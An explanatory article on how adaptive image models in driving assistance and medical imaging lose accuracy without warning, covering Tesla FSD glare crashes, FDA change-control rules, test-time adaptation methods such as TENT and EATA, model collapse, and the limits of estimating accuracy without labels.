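# Silent failure of adaptive AI models in driving and medical imaging: causes, detection and assurance

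## What adaptive models are, and when a failure is silent

An AI model that reads images is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the correct answers that people have supplied for many examples. Many products then use a fixed model, which regulators often call "locked", whose parameters stay the same between releases. An adaptive model's parameters change after deployment, either because the software adjusts them itself or because the maker sends out a new version. Carmakers and hospitals use AI models for tasks where a mistake can injure someone. In both settings a model can fail silently, meaning that it becomes less accurate without anyone noticing, because the correct answers that would show the decline arrive late or never.

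A hospital might use a program to outline tumours on scans so that its radiotherapy team can aim the beam. If the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly in contrast and grain, the program may still draw an outline on every scan, but some outlines will leave out part of the tumour and nobody will get an error message. This example is illustrative, but practitioners know the problem. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on AI in healthcare. One of them, a computer scientist, reported that results for the same condition change with the type of scanner, though an interview cannot establish how large the effect is.

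The driving case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that requires the driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. Its degradation detection should recognise when the camera images have become too poor and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined FSD crashes in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the detection missed common conditions such as sun glare, or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. The drivers may not have known that anything was impairing the system, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July while the inquiry was still open.

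### Three cases that people often confuse

- **Test-time adaptation.** The deployed software adjusts its own parameters on the incoming images while it is making predictions. It has no labels to learn from, a label being the correct answer for a case, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the true position of a pedestrian.
- **Periodic updates.** The maker changes the model, tests the new version and sends it out as a release. Between releases the parameters stay put.
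- **A fixed model in a changing world.** The parameters never move, while scanners, patients, roads and weather do.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise notation for test-time adaptation. Developers train a source model, p₀, once, on labelled data. In ordinary use, p₀ would make every prediction. Under test-time adaptation, the software uses the first batch of unlabelled images to produce p₁, the next batch to produce p₂, and so on. After a month in a busy hospital, the model in use may be p₅₀₀₀, which nobody has tested. With a periodic update, somebody can at least test the new version before a patient or a driver depends on it.

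A system can fall under more than one of these cases over time. A car that receives a new release every few weeks still runs a fixed model between releases, while the world around it changes. In the glare crashes, the light changed while the model's parameters stayed fixed. Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection function on 28 June 2024, and that remedy is a periodic update. It may not have been sufficient, since NHTSA's concern covers both the original and updated versions of the function.

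Official definitions do not always distinguish these cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary treats "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual machine learning, which it defines as learning from new data over time, so that the same input may produce a different output before and after a change. This definition covers both a model that retrains itself overnight and one that engineers retrain once a year. But the FDA's advice to manufacturers, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), separates modifications that software makes automatically ("continuous learning") from those that involve human review or decisions.

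### What cars and clinics use in late 2026

Official records suggest that models in cars receive periodic updates, models in clinics are fixed or updated occasionally, and test-time adaptation is a research method.

The best evidence on cars concerns one manufacturer, Tesla. NHTSA asks the company for a list of FSD release versions, the version each car was running at the time of each crash, and comparisons of performance across versions. It also asks what Tesla means by "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents on system performance. These requests are consistent with a system that changes release by release. The agency's two published summaries of the investigation describe no car that alters its own driving model on the road. Other makers may work differently, but a claim that one of them sells a continuously self-adapting system would need separate evidence.

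About 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, had US marketing authorisation by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The same briefing explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to submit a new application, unless the change is listed in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA authorised along with the device.

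Few makers have such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The other 751 would need a new filing each time they modified themselves in a way that significantly affects safety, which would defeat the purpose of self-modification. A plan can also cover retraining by engineers, so having one does not show that a device adapts itself. At most 43 of these devices therefore had advance permission for significant self-modification, and possibly none did. The Congressional Research Service describes no authorised device that retrains itself in a clinic, and MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide and a weaker source, describes most authorised devices as locked.

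The question is still open for newer products. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. It appeared to have authorised no such devices by June. According to the law firm Katten, the agency's discussion paper raises continuous learning in deployed devices as one of several monitoring problems.

### Kinds of shift

A model's accuracy depends on the data as much as on the parameters. Training data come from a distribution P₀ over pairs of an input x, such as an image, and its label y. The data in use at time k come from a distribution Pₖ. A distribution shift occurs when Pₖ differs from P₀. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a medical device trained on one demographic group and used on another.

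In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer, P(y | x), does not. The new scanner is an example, since it changes how the tumour looks in the image but not where the tumour's edge is. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists snow, fog, night and sunset as driving equivalents, along with hardware faults that add noise or displace pixels. It separates these from what it calls semantic shift, where the objects themselves look unfamiliar, as when a pedestrian detector trained on summer images is shown people in winter coats. The paper notes that the field has no agreed naming convention, and the same word can mean different things in two papers.

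Adaptation can help when an image's appearance changes, but severe glare can erase part of its content. If the sun has turned part of the image plain white, that part may hold no trace of the car ahead, and no setting of the parameters will recover it. The car then needs another sensor, or a driver who gets a warning in time.

A concept shift changes the relation between an input and its correct answer. Suppose a new guideline lowers the size at which a spot on the lung calls for a follow-up scan. The same image now has a different correct answer, so a model that used to be right about it is now wrong. A change in traffic law could do the same to a driving system. Monitoring the images alone would not detect the shift, because the images have not changed. Owens and colleagues include new treatment guidelines among the causes of failing predictions, along with changes in how common a disease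 is and new laboratory hardware.

A model's calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right, can worsen when a disease becomes more or less common. In the FDA glossary's example, if a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 in every 100 of them should have it. Suppose the hospital then starts screening a population in which the cancer is half as common, but tumours and healthy tissue look the same as before. The model will still give some patients a 20% probability, but by Bayes' rule only about 11 in every 100 of them will have cancer.

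### What counts as a failure, and as silence

Schirmer and colleagues measure performance by risk, the average loss over the data a model receives. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. They define failure as the risk in use, averaged over the whole period since deployment, exceeding the source model's risk on its original kind of data by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Because of this averaging, a sudden rise in errors may not count as a failure until many batches later. For example, if a model has a 5% error rate for 100 batches and the rate then jumps to 30%, a tolerance of five percentage points is not exceeded until the 26th bad batch, when the running average passes 10%. This delay occurs even for an observer who has every label.

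A failure is silent if performance has fallen below the acceptable level, no alarm has gone off, and the people responsible cannot see the fall in the ordinary course of their work. A camera that goes black is an obvious failure. One of the experts whom Owens and colleagues interviewed described a silent one in a hospital laboratory system, which was conventional software, not AI. It produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. Most of the interviewees could also describe particular failures of AI models, and in nearly all of these examples somebody had found the decline by chance or through an improvised check. These accounts can only include failures that somebody discovered.

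The glare crashes are borderline cases of silent failure, because in some of them an alert may have sounded just before the impact. An alert that leaves the driver no time to act is no more useful than none, so it makes sense to count the failure as silent until the alert sounded.

### When the truth arrives

In medicine, the label often takes months to arrive, because it comes from a biopsy or a follow-up scan ordered after a radiologist sees a suspicious area. If the model marks nothing and the radiologist also sees nothing suspicious, there is usually no biopsy, and a missed cancer may surface years later at another hospital. No natural event shows whether an outline on a scan is correct. A biopsy can establish that tissue is malignant, but a specialist must judge where its edge lies and draw it by hand. That drawing is only what the FDA glossary calls a reference standard, the best available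 way of establishing the truth, and specialists differ on where the edge lies.

In driving, a crash or a driver taking over can reveal a model's error within seconds, but both are poor signals. A driver may take over because of an error, nerves or a planned stop. A crash shows that something went wrong, but not which part of the software was at fault. If the model misses an object that is not in the car's path, the car drives on and there is no sign of the error. Even crashes are not reliably identified. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its own data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with the system engaged, and the agency believes that this could have led to under-reporting.

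The labels that do arrive are also a biased sample. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and flags 50, and biopsies confirm cancer in 40 of these. The hospital knows that four in five flags are right, but it doesn't yet know whether any of the other 950 patients have cancer. The biopsy results would be the same whether the model found every cancer or missed another 20, a third of the total.

### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

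A classifier gives each possible answer a score, with all the scores adding up to one, and the software displays the answer with the highest score. It does this even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a driving model trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset that has no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model will label it as something else unless its designers have built in a way to reject an input.

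The score is not a reliable safeguard, because the software computes it from the image and the parameters without comparing the output with the correct answer. Neural networks can produce wrong outputs with high confidence, so Ferreira and colleagues hold that raw output scores cannot serve as a failure detector. A clinician sees the same crisp line in a good outline and in one that cuts through the tumour. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a display showing no vehicle ahead looks the same whether the road is clear or the software has missed a car. According to NHTSA, in the further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

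### The case for adapting

The FDA glossary defines a locked model as one that produces the same output each time it receives the same input. The agency adds that this can help ensure consistent performance, but forbidding changes to a model after approval does not keep its error rate constant, because its inputs still change. A clinical informaticist whose team calculates whether predictions are drifting told Owens and colleagues that "they always do". The same article cites a STAT news report suggesting that models for predicting sepsis can do no better than chance after a few years. Those models use patient records, so the result does not carry over to imaging, but imaging models can also become less accurate as their inputs change.

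The obvious remedy, collecting fresh labelled data wherever conditions differ, is expensive because specialists must be paid to mark up scans from each hospital and each new machine, and annotators to mark up road scenes in each kind of weather. Ferreira and colleagues also point out that training data cannot cover all real conditions. The places that most need local data often have none. Owens and colleagues cite a review of five years of articles on diagnostic algorithms in the United States, in which 71% of the studies used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states did not appear. Test-time adaptation needs only the unlabelled images that a hospital or a car already produces. It can preserve high accuracy under a variety of shifts, and Schirmer and colleagues regard it as a powerful way to prolong a model's working life.

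They also call it a temporary solution. Adapting models can lose accuracy under severe shifts or after adapting for a long time, and in some documented cases accuracy has dropped to nearly zero, often silently. A hospital looking for problems with a fixed model can start with dated events, such as the delivery of a scanner or the issue of a guideline. If a model has degraded through its own updates, there may be no such event to find.

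## How a model that learns from its own outputs goes wrong

Software that adapts a model without labels has only the incoming images and the model's own answers to work with. The simplest method uses only statistics of the images. The others treat the model's answers as a guide to what is correct, so the model can learn from its own mistakes and make more of them.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

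A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes on a set of features, which are numbers that measure patterns such as edges or textures. Many networks contain normalisation layers that keep these numbers in a standard range. For a feature x, such a layer computes

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, and then x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. In a fixed model, μ and σ come from the training images. If a new scanner makes every image brighter, the features are off-centre, so later layers receive values that rarely occurred in training. The simplest form of test-time adaptation replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, which removes the overall change. It does not change γ, β or any other learned parameter.

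Recomputing the statistics can account for most of the benefit of adapting. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with added noise, blur and simulated weather. At the highest severity, the model got 40.8% of the images wrong without adaptation. Recomputing the statistics cut this to 17.3%, and the full TENT method cut it to 14.3%. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) found a similar pattern when averaging over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and TENT raised it by 13.3.

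### Minimising entropy

TENT adds a step that learns from the model's own predictions. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the possible classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues chose it because predictions with low entropy were more often right on corrupted images. For each batch, the software does the following:

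1. It recomputes μ and σ as the images pass through the layers.
2. It outputs the predictions and calculates their average entropy.
3. It changes γ and β slightly, in the direction that lowers the entropy.
4. It uses the changed parameters for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes, TENT had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone. But the same paper reports that adapting a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

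Suppose a model must classify a piece of tissue as "tumour" or "normal". The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so calculating it requires the true label.

| Confidence in the predicted class | Entropy | Log loss if the prediction is right | Log loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

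Raising the model's confidence in its prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 halves the entropy, so the update does this whichever class is true. The loss falls if the prediction is right, but rises from 0.92 to 2.30 if it is wrong.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues recognised that a model can trivially minimise entropy on a single image by putting all the probability on the class it already rates most likely. To guard against this, they use the same parameters for the whole batch, so a change that makes one prediction more confident may make another less so. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach, but a model that labels every image "normal" with full confidence still has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

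TENT can also do harm when there is little to correct. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that it lowered accuracy in 6 of their 75 conditions, all mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus on which the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points on slightly brightened images.

### Averaged teachers and filtered samples

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed a method called CoTTA for surroundings that keep changing, as when a car leaves a tunnel and the sudden light overexposes its camera. TENT in effect uses the model's current prediction as its own pseudo-label. CoTTA takes the pseudo-label from a second copy of the network, the teacher. Both copies start out as the source model. For each batch, the software trains the other copy, the student, to agree with the teacher, and then moves the teacher's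 parameters θ′ a little way towards the student's parameters θ:

θ′ₜ₊₁ = αθ′ₜ + (1 − α)θₜ₊₁

Averaging protects the teacher much better against brief mistakes than against persistent ones. If α is 0.999, a single bad update to the student moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way towards the student. But if the student keeps the same error for 1,000 batches, the teacher moves 63% of the way towards that error.

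CoTTA has two more safeguards. When the source model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher averages its own predictions over several altered copies of that image. CoTTA also resets a small random selection of the student's weights to their source values at every step.

Another approach is to learn only from selected images. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted corrupted images by entropy, adapted a model on different portions of them, and found that including images with very high entropy hurt the result. Their method, EATA, skips images whose entropy is above a threshold and gives more weight to the remaining images with lower entropy. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier predictions, since these add little, and penalises large changes to important parameters.

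In their version of EATA, Guha Majumdar and Saha set the entropy threshold at 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes. With two classes this is 0.277, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.92, so neither prediction in the table above would pass. The filter removes uncertain predictions but lets through confident ones, whether right or wrong.

Niu and several of the same colleagues then developed SAR in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023). SAR keeps the entropy filter and adds a search for flat regions, meaning parameter values whose neighbours give nearly the same entropy. It finds them by minimising both the entropy and the largest change in entropy that a small shift in the parameters can cause. A noisy update is then less likely to alter the model's behaviour drastically. SAR also restores the original parameters if the running average of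 the entropy falls too low. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with terms that keep both the model's features and its outputs varied.

### The feedback loop

Suppose, for simplicity, that the software can adjust only one number, which shifts every image's score towards "normal" or "tumour". In a batch of 32 images, it predicts "normal" for 27 and "tumour" for 5, all with similar confidence. The software adjusts the shift to make its predictions more confident, so each image adds a pull towards its own predicted label. These pulls would cancel if the batch were evenly split, but here the 27 outweigh the 5 and all 32 scores move towards "normal". The least certain of the five may then cross over to "normal". A similar next batch would then split 28 to 4, making the pull towards "normal" stronger.

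A real network can also change its features so that the two groups move apart, in which case adaptation corrects errors. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, observed both outcomes with a model that classifies small patches of breast tissue. They trained it on one hospital's images and adapted it to images from other hospitals, where about half the patches contained tumour. At one hospital, the model labelled 62.8% of the patches normal before adaptation and 52.4% afterwards, close to the true figure of 49.8%. At another, it labelled 85.0% normal before adaptation and 100% afterwards.

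The paper traces the initial bias to the distribution shift. In a trained network, images of the same class form a cluster, and a decision boundary separates the clusters. A change of scanner or stain can push part of the tumour cluster across the boundary. This kind of entropy minimisation leaves the boundary in place and tightens the group on each side, so the stray tumour patches move deeper into the normal group. Each update then starts from a more biased position than the last. *CAMA* (2026) proves a related result for vision-language models, which match images with text: corruption compresses the image features, the compression biases the predictions, and entropy minimisation amplifies the bias.

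The loop ends in model collapse, in which the model gives every input the same answer or one of a few answers. Nielen and colleagues show an extreme case with photographs in simulated fog. Before adaptation, the model labelled 25.5% of them "geyser", although only 0.2% belonged to that class. After adaptation, it labelled 99.3% of them "geyser".

### What makes collapse more likely

Small batches make the recomputed statistics unreliable. The sampling error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so a batch of 4 gives about four times the error of a batch of 64. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the effect on ROID, a method that keeps blending the adapted parameters with those of the source model. On one stream of corrupted photographs, ROID was 49% accurate with batches of 64, 17% with batches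 of 4 and 0.1% with batches of 2, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Software can store images until it has a large enough batch, but this delays adaptation. Some networks normalise each image separately and so don't depend on the batch. Nielen and colleagues used a network of this type, and it still collapsed, so better statistics do not remove the feedback loop.

Batches of similar images cause a related problem. At 30 frames per second, a camera fills a batch of 64 in about two seconds, and if the car is waiting at a junction, the batch holds 64 near copies of one scene. Subtracting the batch mean removes whatever the images have in common, which may include the object the model should recognise. A scanner that spends a morning on patients with the same disease could produce the same effect. The damage depends heavily on the method. When Lim and colleagues reordered a stream so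 that images of the same class tended to arrive together, EATA's accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 47.5%, while the accuracy of DATTA, a method based on aligning distributions, fell from 34.6% to about 3%.

Unbalanced classes can start the loop even when the model's answers are mostly right. If 5 in every 1,000 women in a screening programme have breast cancer, nearly every image pushes the model towards predicting "normal". A model that had collapsed completely would call every image normal, so it would be right 99.5% of the time and miss every cancer. Lim and colleagues point out that, without labels, nobody can tell whether one-sided predictions come from a collapsing model or from a one-sided group of inputs.

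The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too high, a few biased batches can shift the model a long way before more typical ones offset them. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues lowered the rate in proportion when they used smaller batches. A very low rate is safer but slows the response to a real change in conditions. Developers usually choose the rate by trying several values on labelled data, but a hospital with plenty of labelled data from its new scanner would have less need for test-time adaptation.

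Small errors can add up over long runs. If every update has a slight bias in the same direction, 10,000 updates move the parameters about as far as 100 updates at a hundred times the learning rate. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes how noisy pseudo-labels can cause errors to build up gradually in the parameters when conditions keep changing. A model may also lose abilities it started with. Niu and colleagues found that adapted models became less accurate than the source model on images of the original, uncorrupted kind. A driving model that had adapted to a week of snow might therefore do worse in clear weather than it did before adapting.

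### Why uncertainty can fall while errors rise

When there are no labels, a fixed model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, can give some warning of error, because heavier image corruption tends to raise both. This relation holds across images when the parameters stay the same. Entropy minimisation changes the parameters to lower the entropy, so a fall in entropy shows that the optimisation is working but does not show whether the error has fallen too.

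At the hospital where the tissue model collapsed, 50.4% of the patches contained tumour. Before adaptation the model labelled only 15.0% of patches as tumour, so it was already missing at least seven in ten of the tumour patches. After adaptation it missed all of them. Someone tracking only the average entropy could have mistaken this for an improvement.

SAR's emergency rule therefore treats very low entropy as a warning. Lim and colleagues instead average the model's raw scores over all the images in a batch, convert the result to probabilities and measure how concentrated these are. In a varied batch, a working model can be confident about each image while the average stays spread over many classes, but a collapsed model's average is concentrated too. On their hardest streams, the correlation between this measure and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

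Even an observer with labels can miss a collapse. Nielen and colleagues warn that accuracy averaged over a whole run can hide a collapse near the end. They set aside 20% of each hospital's images and tested the final adapted model on those.

### Two studies of long streams

In a March 2026 paper, Lim and colleagues found collapse over long streams. Guha Majumdar and Saha found none in a paper that August, but the two studies had very different designs.

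| | Lim and colleagues | Guha Majumdar and Saha |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Corrupted ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 classes |
| Length of one stream | About 7.5 million images, or more than 110,000 batches of 64 | 256 batches |
| Conditions | Corruptions that fade into one another, at three levels of difficulty | Six corruptions at the highest severity, in blocks of 32 batches |
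| Source model's accuracy | 33.9%, 16.9% and 1.3% at the three levels | About 56% on average at that severity |
| Number of streams | Nine per level | One |

Lim and colleagues count a method as collapsed when its accuracy is below the source model's. The next table gives some of their accuracy results in percent, averaged over the nine streams at each level. ETA is EATA without the penalty on changing important parameters.

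| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |

On the hard streams, ETA and EATA ended up less accurate than the source model, which had never adapted. ETA at first assigned images to many different classes, then abruptly to fewer, and eventually to none of the ten classes tracked over time. CoTTA did worse than the source model on the easy and medium streams, although its designers built it for continual change.

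In the shorter study, the stream returned to two of the corruptions after 160 batches of other material. TENT's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise and stayed near 86.6% on motion blur. Accuracy with EATA and with recomputed statistics did not decline either.

The difference in length probably explains much of the disagreement. When Lim and colleagues reset ETA to the source model every 1,000 batches, it averaged 9.8% accuracy on the hard streams, compared with 0.3% on the same streams without resets. ETA was therefore still useful for some time after each reset, and a test of 256 batches could easily have ended before any collapse. But length cannot explain all of the disagreement, because EATA kept 49.5% accuracy over easy streams that were just as long.

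The model's initial accuracy also seems to matter. A source model that is right 1.3% of the time produces almost entirely wrong pseudo-labels, whereas one that starts at 56%, and rises to about 80% once it has new statistics, produces mostly correct ones to learn from. The easy and hard streams also contain different mixtures of corruptions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of initial accuracy.

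The shorter study is less reassuring than it looks, because TENT's small gain may partly come from seeing the same images twice. Recomputed statistics carry nothing over from one batch to the next, so their identical scores on both visits to each repeated corruption (72.46% for one and 85.94% for the other) suggest that the images were reused.

EATA hardly adapted. Its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. The paper attributes this to EATA's reliability filter, but the filter against repetitive images is a likelier cause. That filter skipped any prediction whose cosine similarity to the running average exceeded 0.05. With ten equally common classes, the average is close to a tenth for each class, so every possible prediction has a similarity of at least 0.32 and almost no image could pass. With 1,000 classes the minimum is about 0.03, so the same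 threshold lets confident predictions through.

The hard streams show what can happen rather than what is likely in a clinic, since nobody would knowingly deploy a model that is right 1.3% of the time. A slower decline in the same paper may be more relevant. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches 20 times. ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% in the first round to 34.2% in the last, compared with 32.5% for the source model. It never fell below the source model's accuracy, but it lost most of its initial improvement.

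### Resets, anchoring and limited updates

The simplest remedy is to restore the source model at regular intervals. *RDumb* (2023) introduced this as a baseline, typically with a reset every 1,000 batches. Each reset stops errors from accumulating further and brings back the model that the maker tested, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since the last reset. *RDumb++* (2026) adds that a fixed schedule ignores how the data are drifting, so a reset can come too early, or too late to prevent a collapse.

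Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of the resets on their hard streams lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and that the model then needed an average of 214 batches to recover. With a camera running at 30 frames per second and batches of 64 frames, recovery would take more than seven minutes of driving.

Their own method resets only when the predictions in a batch become more concentrated than their running average. It restores at least half of the layers, starting from the output, because damage from wrong labels tends to begin there. The harmful resets then caused a drop of 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches. Added to ROID, the full method reached 22.2% on the hard streams, compared with 15.4% for fixed resets and 12.5% for none. It also increased the computing time per batch from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds. However, a partial reset leaves an untested mixture of source and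 adapted layers.

Anchoring keeps the model near its starting point all the time. EATA adds a penalty to the entropy:

R = Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, θᵢ⁰ is its source value and ωᵢ is its importance. The software estimates ωᵢ from how strongly the loss on familiar images responds to small changes in that parameter. This calculation normally uses labels, but *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) explains that pseudo-labels can replace them, and that the software needs to do it only once, before adaptation begins. The calculation still needs images from the original distribution. *RDumb* criticises EATA's published code for using clean ImageNet images here, because the method is supposed to have no access to that distribution.

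Anchoring raised accuracy from 19.0% with ETA to 39.2% with EATA on the medium streams, but only from 0.3% to 0.8% on the hard ones. A stronger penalty would hold the model closer to the source model, but this helps little if the source model is itself failing in the new conditions.

Another way to restrict the model is to limit the number of adjustable parameters. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Subspace*, argue that updating many parameters tends to amplify the noise in pseudo-labels and make the parameters drift. Their method, GOLD, freezes the part of the network that extracts features and learns how much to stretch or shrink those features along the 64 directions to which the model's output is most sensitive. If all the adjustments are zero, the features stay unchanged. A model restricted in this way cannot correct an error that lies outside those directions.

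A model can still collapse when only a few of its parameters can change. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, ETA could change only about 53,000 of the network's 25.5 million parameters (0.2%), yet its accuracy fell to 0.3% on the hard streams.

Nielen and colleagues counter the bias towards dominant classes by dividing each image's contribution to the loss by how often the model has recently predicted that image's class. On standard ImageNet-C at the highest severity, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 32.2% for TENT. The estimate of how often each class occurs can become unreliable when batches are tiny or when the true mix of classes is very uneven, as it always is in screening.

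All of these remedies have settings that someone must choose, and a poor choice can undo the benefit. When Lim and colleagues tried a version of their method with fixed reset intervals, average accuracy over the three levels was 35.9% with a reset every 20,000 batches and 7.7% with one every 1,000. They chose the settings for their main method using a small labelled part of one hard stream. A hospital or carmaker without labels for its new conditions could not do this.

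## What can be known about accuracy without labels

Choosing good settings for an adapting model requires an estimate of its accuracy in the new conditions. A hospital without labels for those conditions can estimate accuracy from the new images, the model's outputs and the labelled data from before deployment. To do so, it must assume something about how the new cases relate to the old ones, and it can't fully check that assumption without labels for the new cases.

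### Two worlds with the same scans

Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays "disease" with a confidence of 0.9 and the other 900 "normal" with a confidence of 0.99. The hospital could receive exactly these images in two different cases. In the first, 90 of the 100 patients labelled "disease" have it. In the second, a new detector leaves a mark that looks just like the disease on the images of 40 healthy patients, so only 50 of the 100 have it. In both cases, 9 of the 900 patients labelled "normal" are ill.

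| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled "disease" | 100 | 100 |
| Average confidence | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 images | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| "Disease" labels that are right | 90% | 50% |

Every statistic that software can compute without labels is identical in the two worlds, including the entropy, the distance from the training images and the rate of agreement with a second model. Any estimate of the last row is therefore the same in both, so it is wrong by at least 20 percentage points in one of them. More images would not help, because they would have the same distribution in both worlds. Average confidence happens to match the accuracy exactly in the first world, but that does not show that it will still match after the detector changes.

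### The general result

The accuracy of a model in use can be written as

accuracy = average over x of Pₖ(y = ŷ(x) | x)

where ŷ(x) is the model's answer for image x. Unlabelled images show how often each kind of image occurs, and the model supplies ŷ(x). The probability that the answer is right depends on Pₖ(y | x), the relation between image and correct answer, and unlabelled images do not reveal it.

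*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that identifying a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data is, in general, as hard as identifying the best possible predictor for that data. Intuitively, anyone who could work out the accuracy of any model from unlabelled images could try every model and keep the most accurate one. Every estimation method therefore depends on assumptions about how the new data differ from the training data, whether or not its designers state them.

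*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for models that give several possible answers when they are unsure. A list of every possible answer always includes the right one but is useless to a doctor. The paper constructs pairs of situations with the same unlabelled data and shows that any label-free rule that is reliable in both must give needlessly long lists in one of them.

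### Assumptions that make estimation possible

Under covariate shift, only the mix of images has changed, so the old labels still apply. Suppose 80% of the labelled test images were sharp, with an error rate of 2%, and 20% were grainy, with an error rate of 10%, giving an overall error rate of 3.6%. If the hospital now receives equal numbers of each, it can expect an error rate of 6%. Importance weighting makes this adjustment by multiplying the loss on each old case by w(x) = Pₖ(x) / P₀(x), which is how much more common that kind of image has become.

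The calculation also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of new image also occurs in the labelled data. If 30% of the new images have no counterpart in the labelled data, the model could be right about all of them or none, so the error rate could lie anywhere within a range of 30 percentage points. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes proofs of a related limit on adaptation itself, that covariate shift alone does not guarantee success, even if some model exists that would do well on both the old and the new data.

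Another possible assumption is label shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common but ill and healthy patients look the same as before. If a model that flags 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones now flags 13.5% of all patients, then 10% must be ill, because 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. The error rate is then 5.5% of all patients, made up of 1% missed cases and 4.5% false alarms. In the second world above, the same calculation would count the artefact as extra disease.

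Average confidence is a reliable estimate of accuracy only if the model stays calibrated when the data change. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with a model that classifies skin lesions, using images from seven other collections. Average confidence differed from true accuracy by a mean of 20.8 percentage points, and it consistently overestimated accuracy across their experiments.

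Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not need confidence to equal accuracy. It works as follows:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled data from before deployment, say 4%.
2. Find the confidence below which 4% of those cases fall, say 0.7.
3. Count the new cases with a confidence below 0.7. If they make up 11%, the estimated error rate is 11%.

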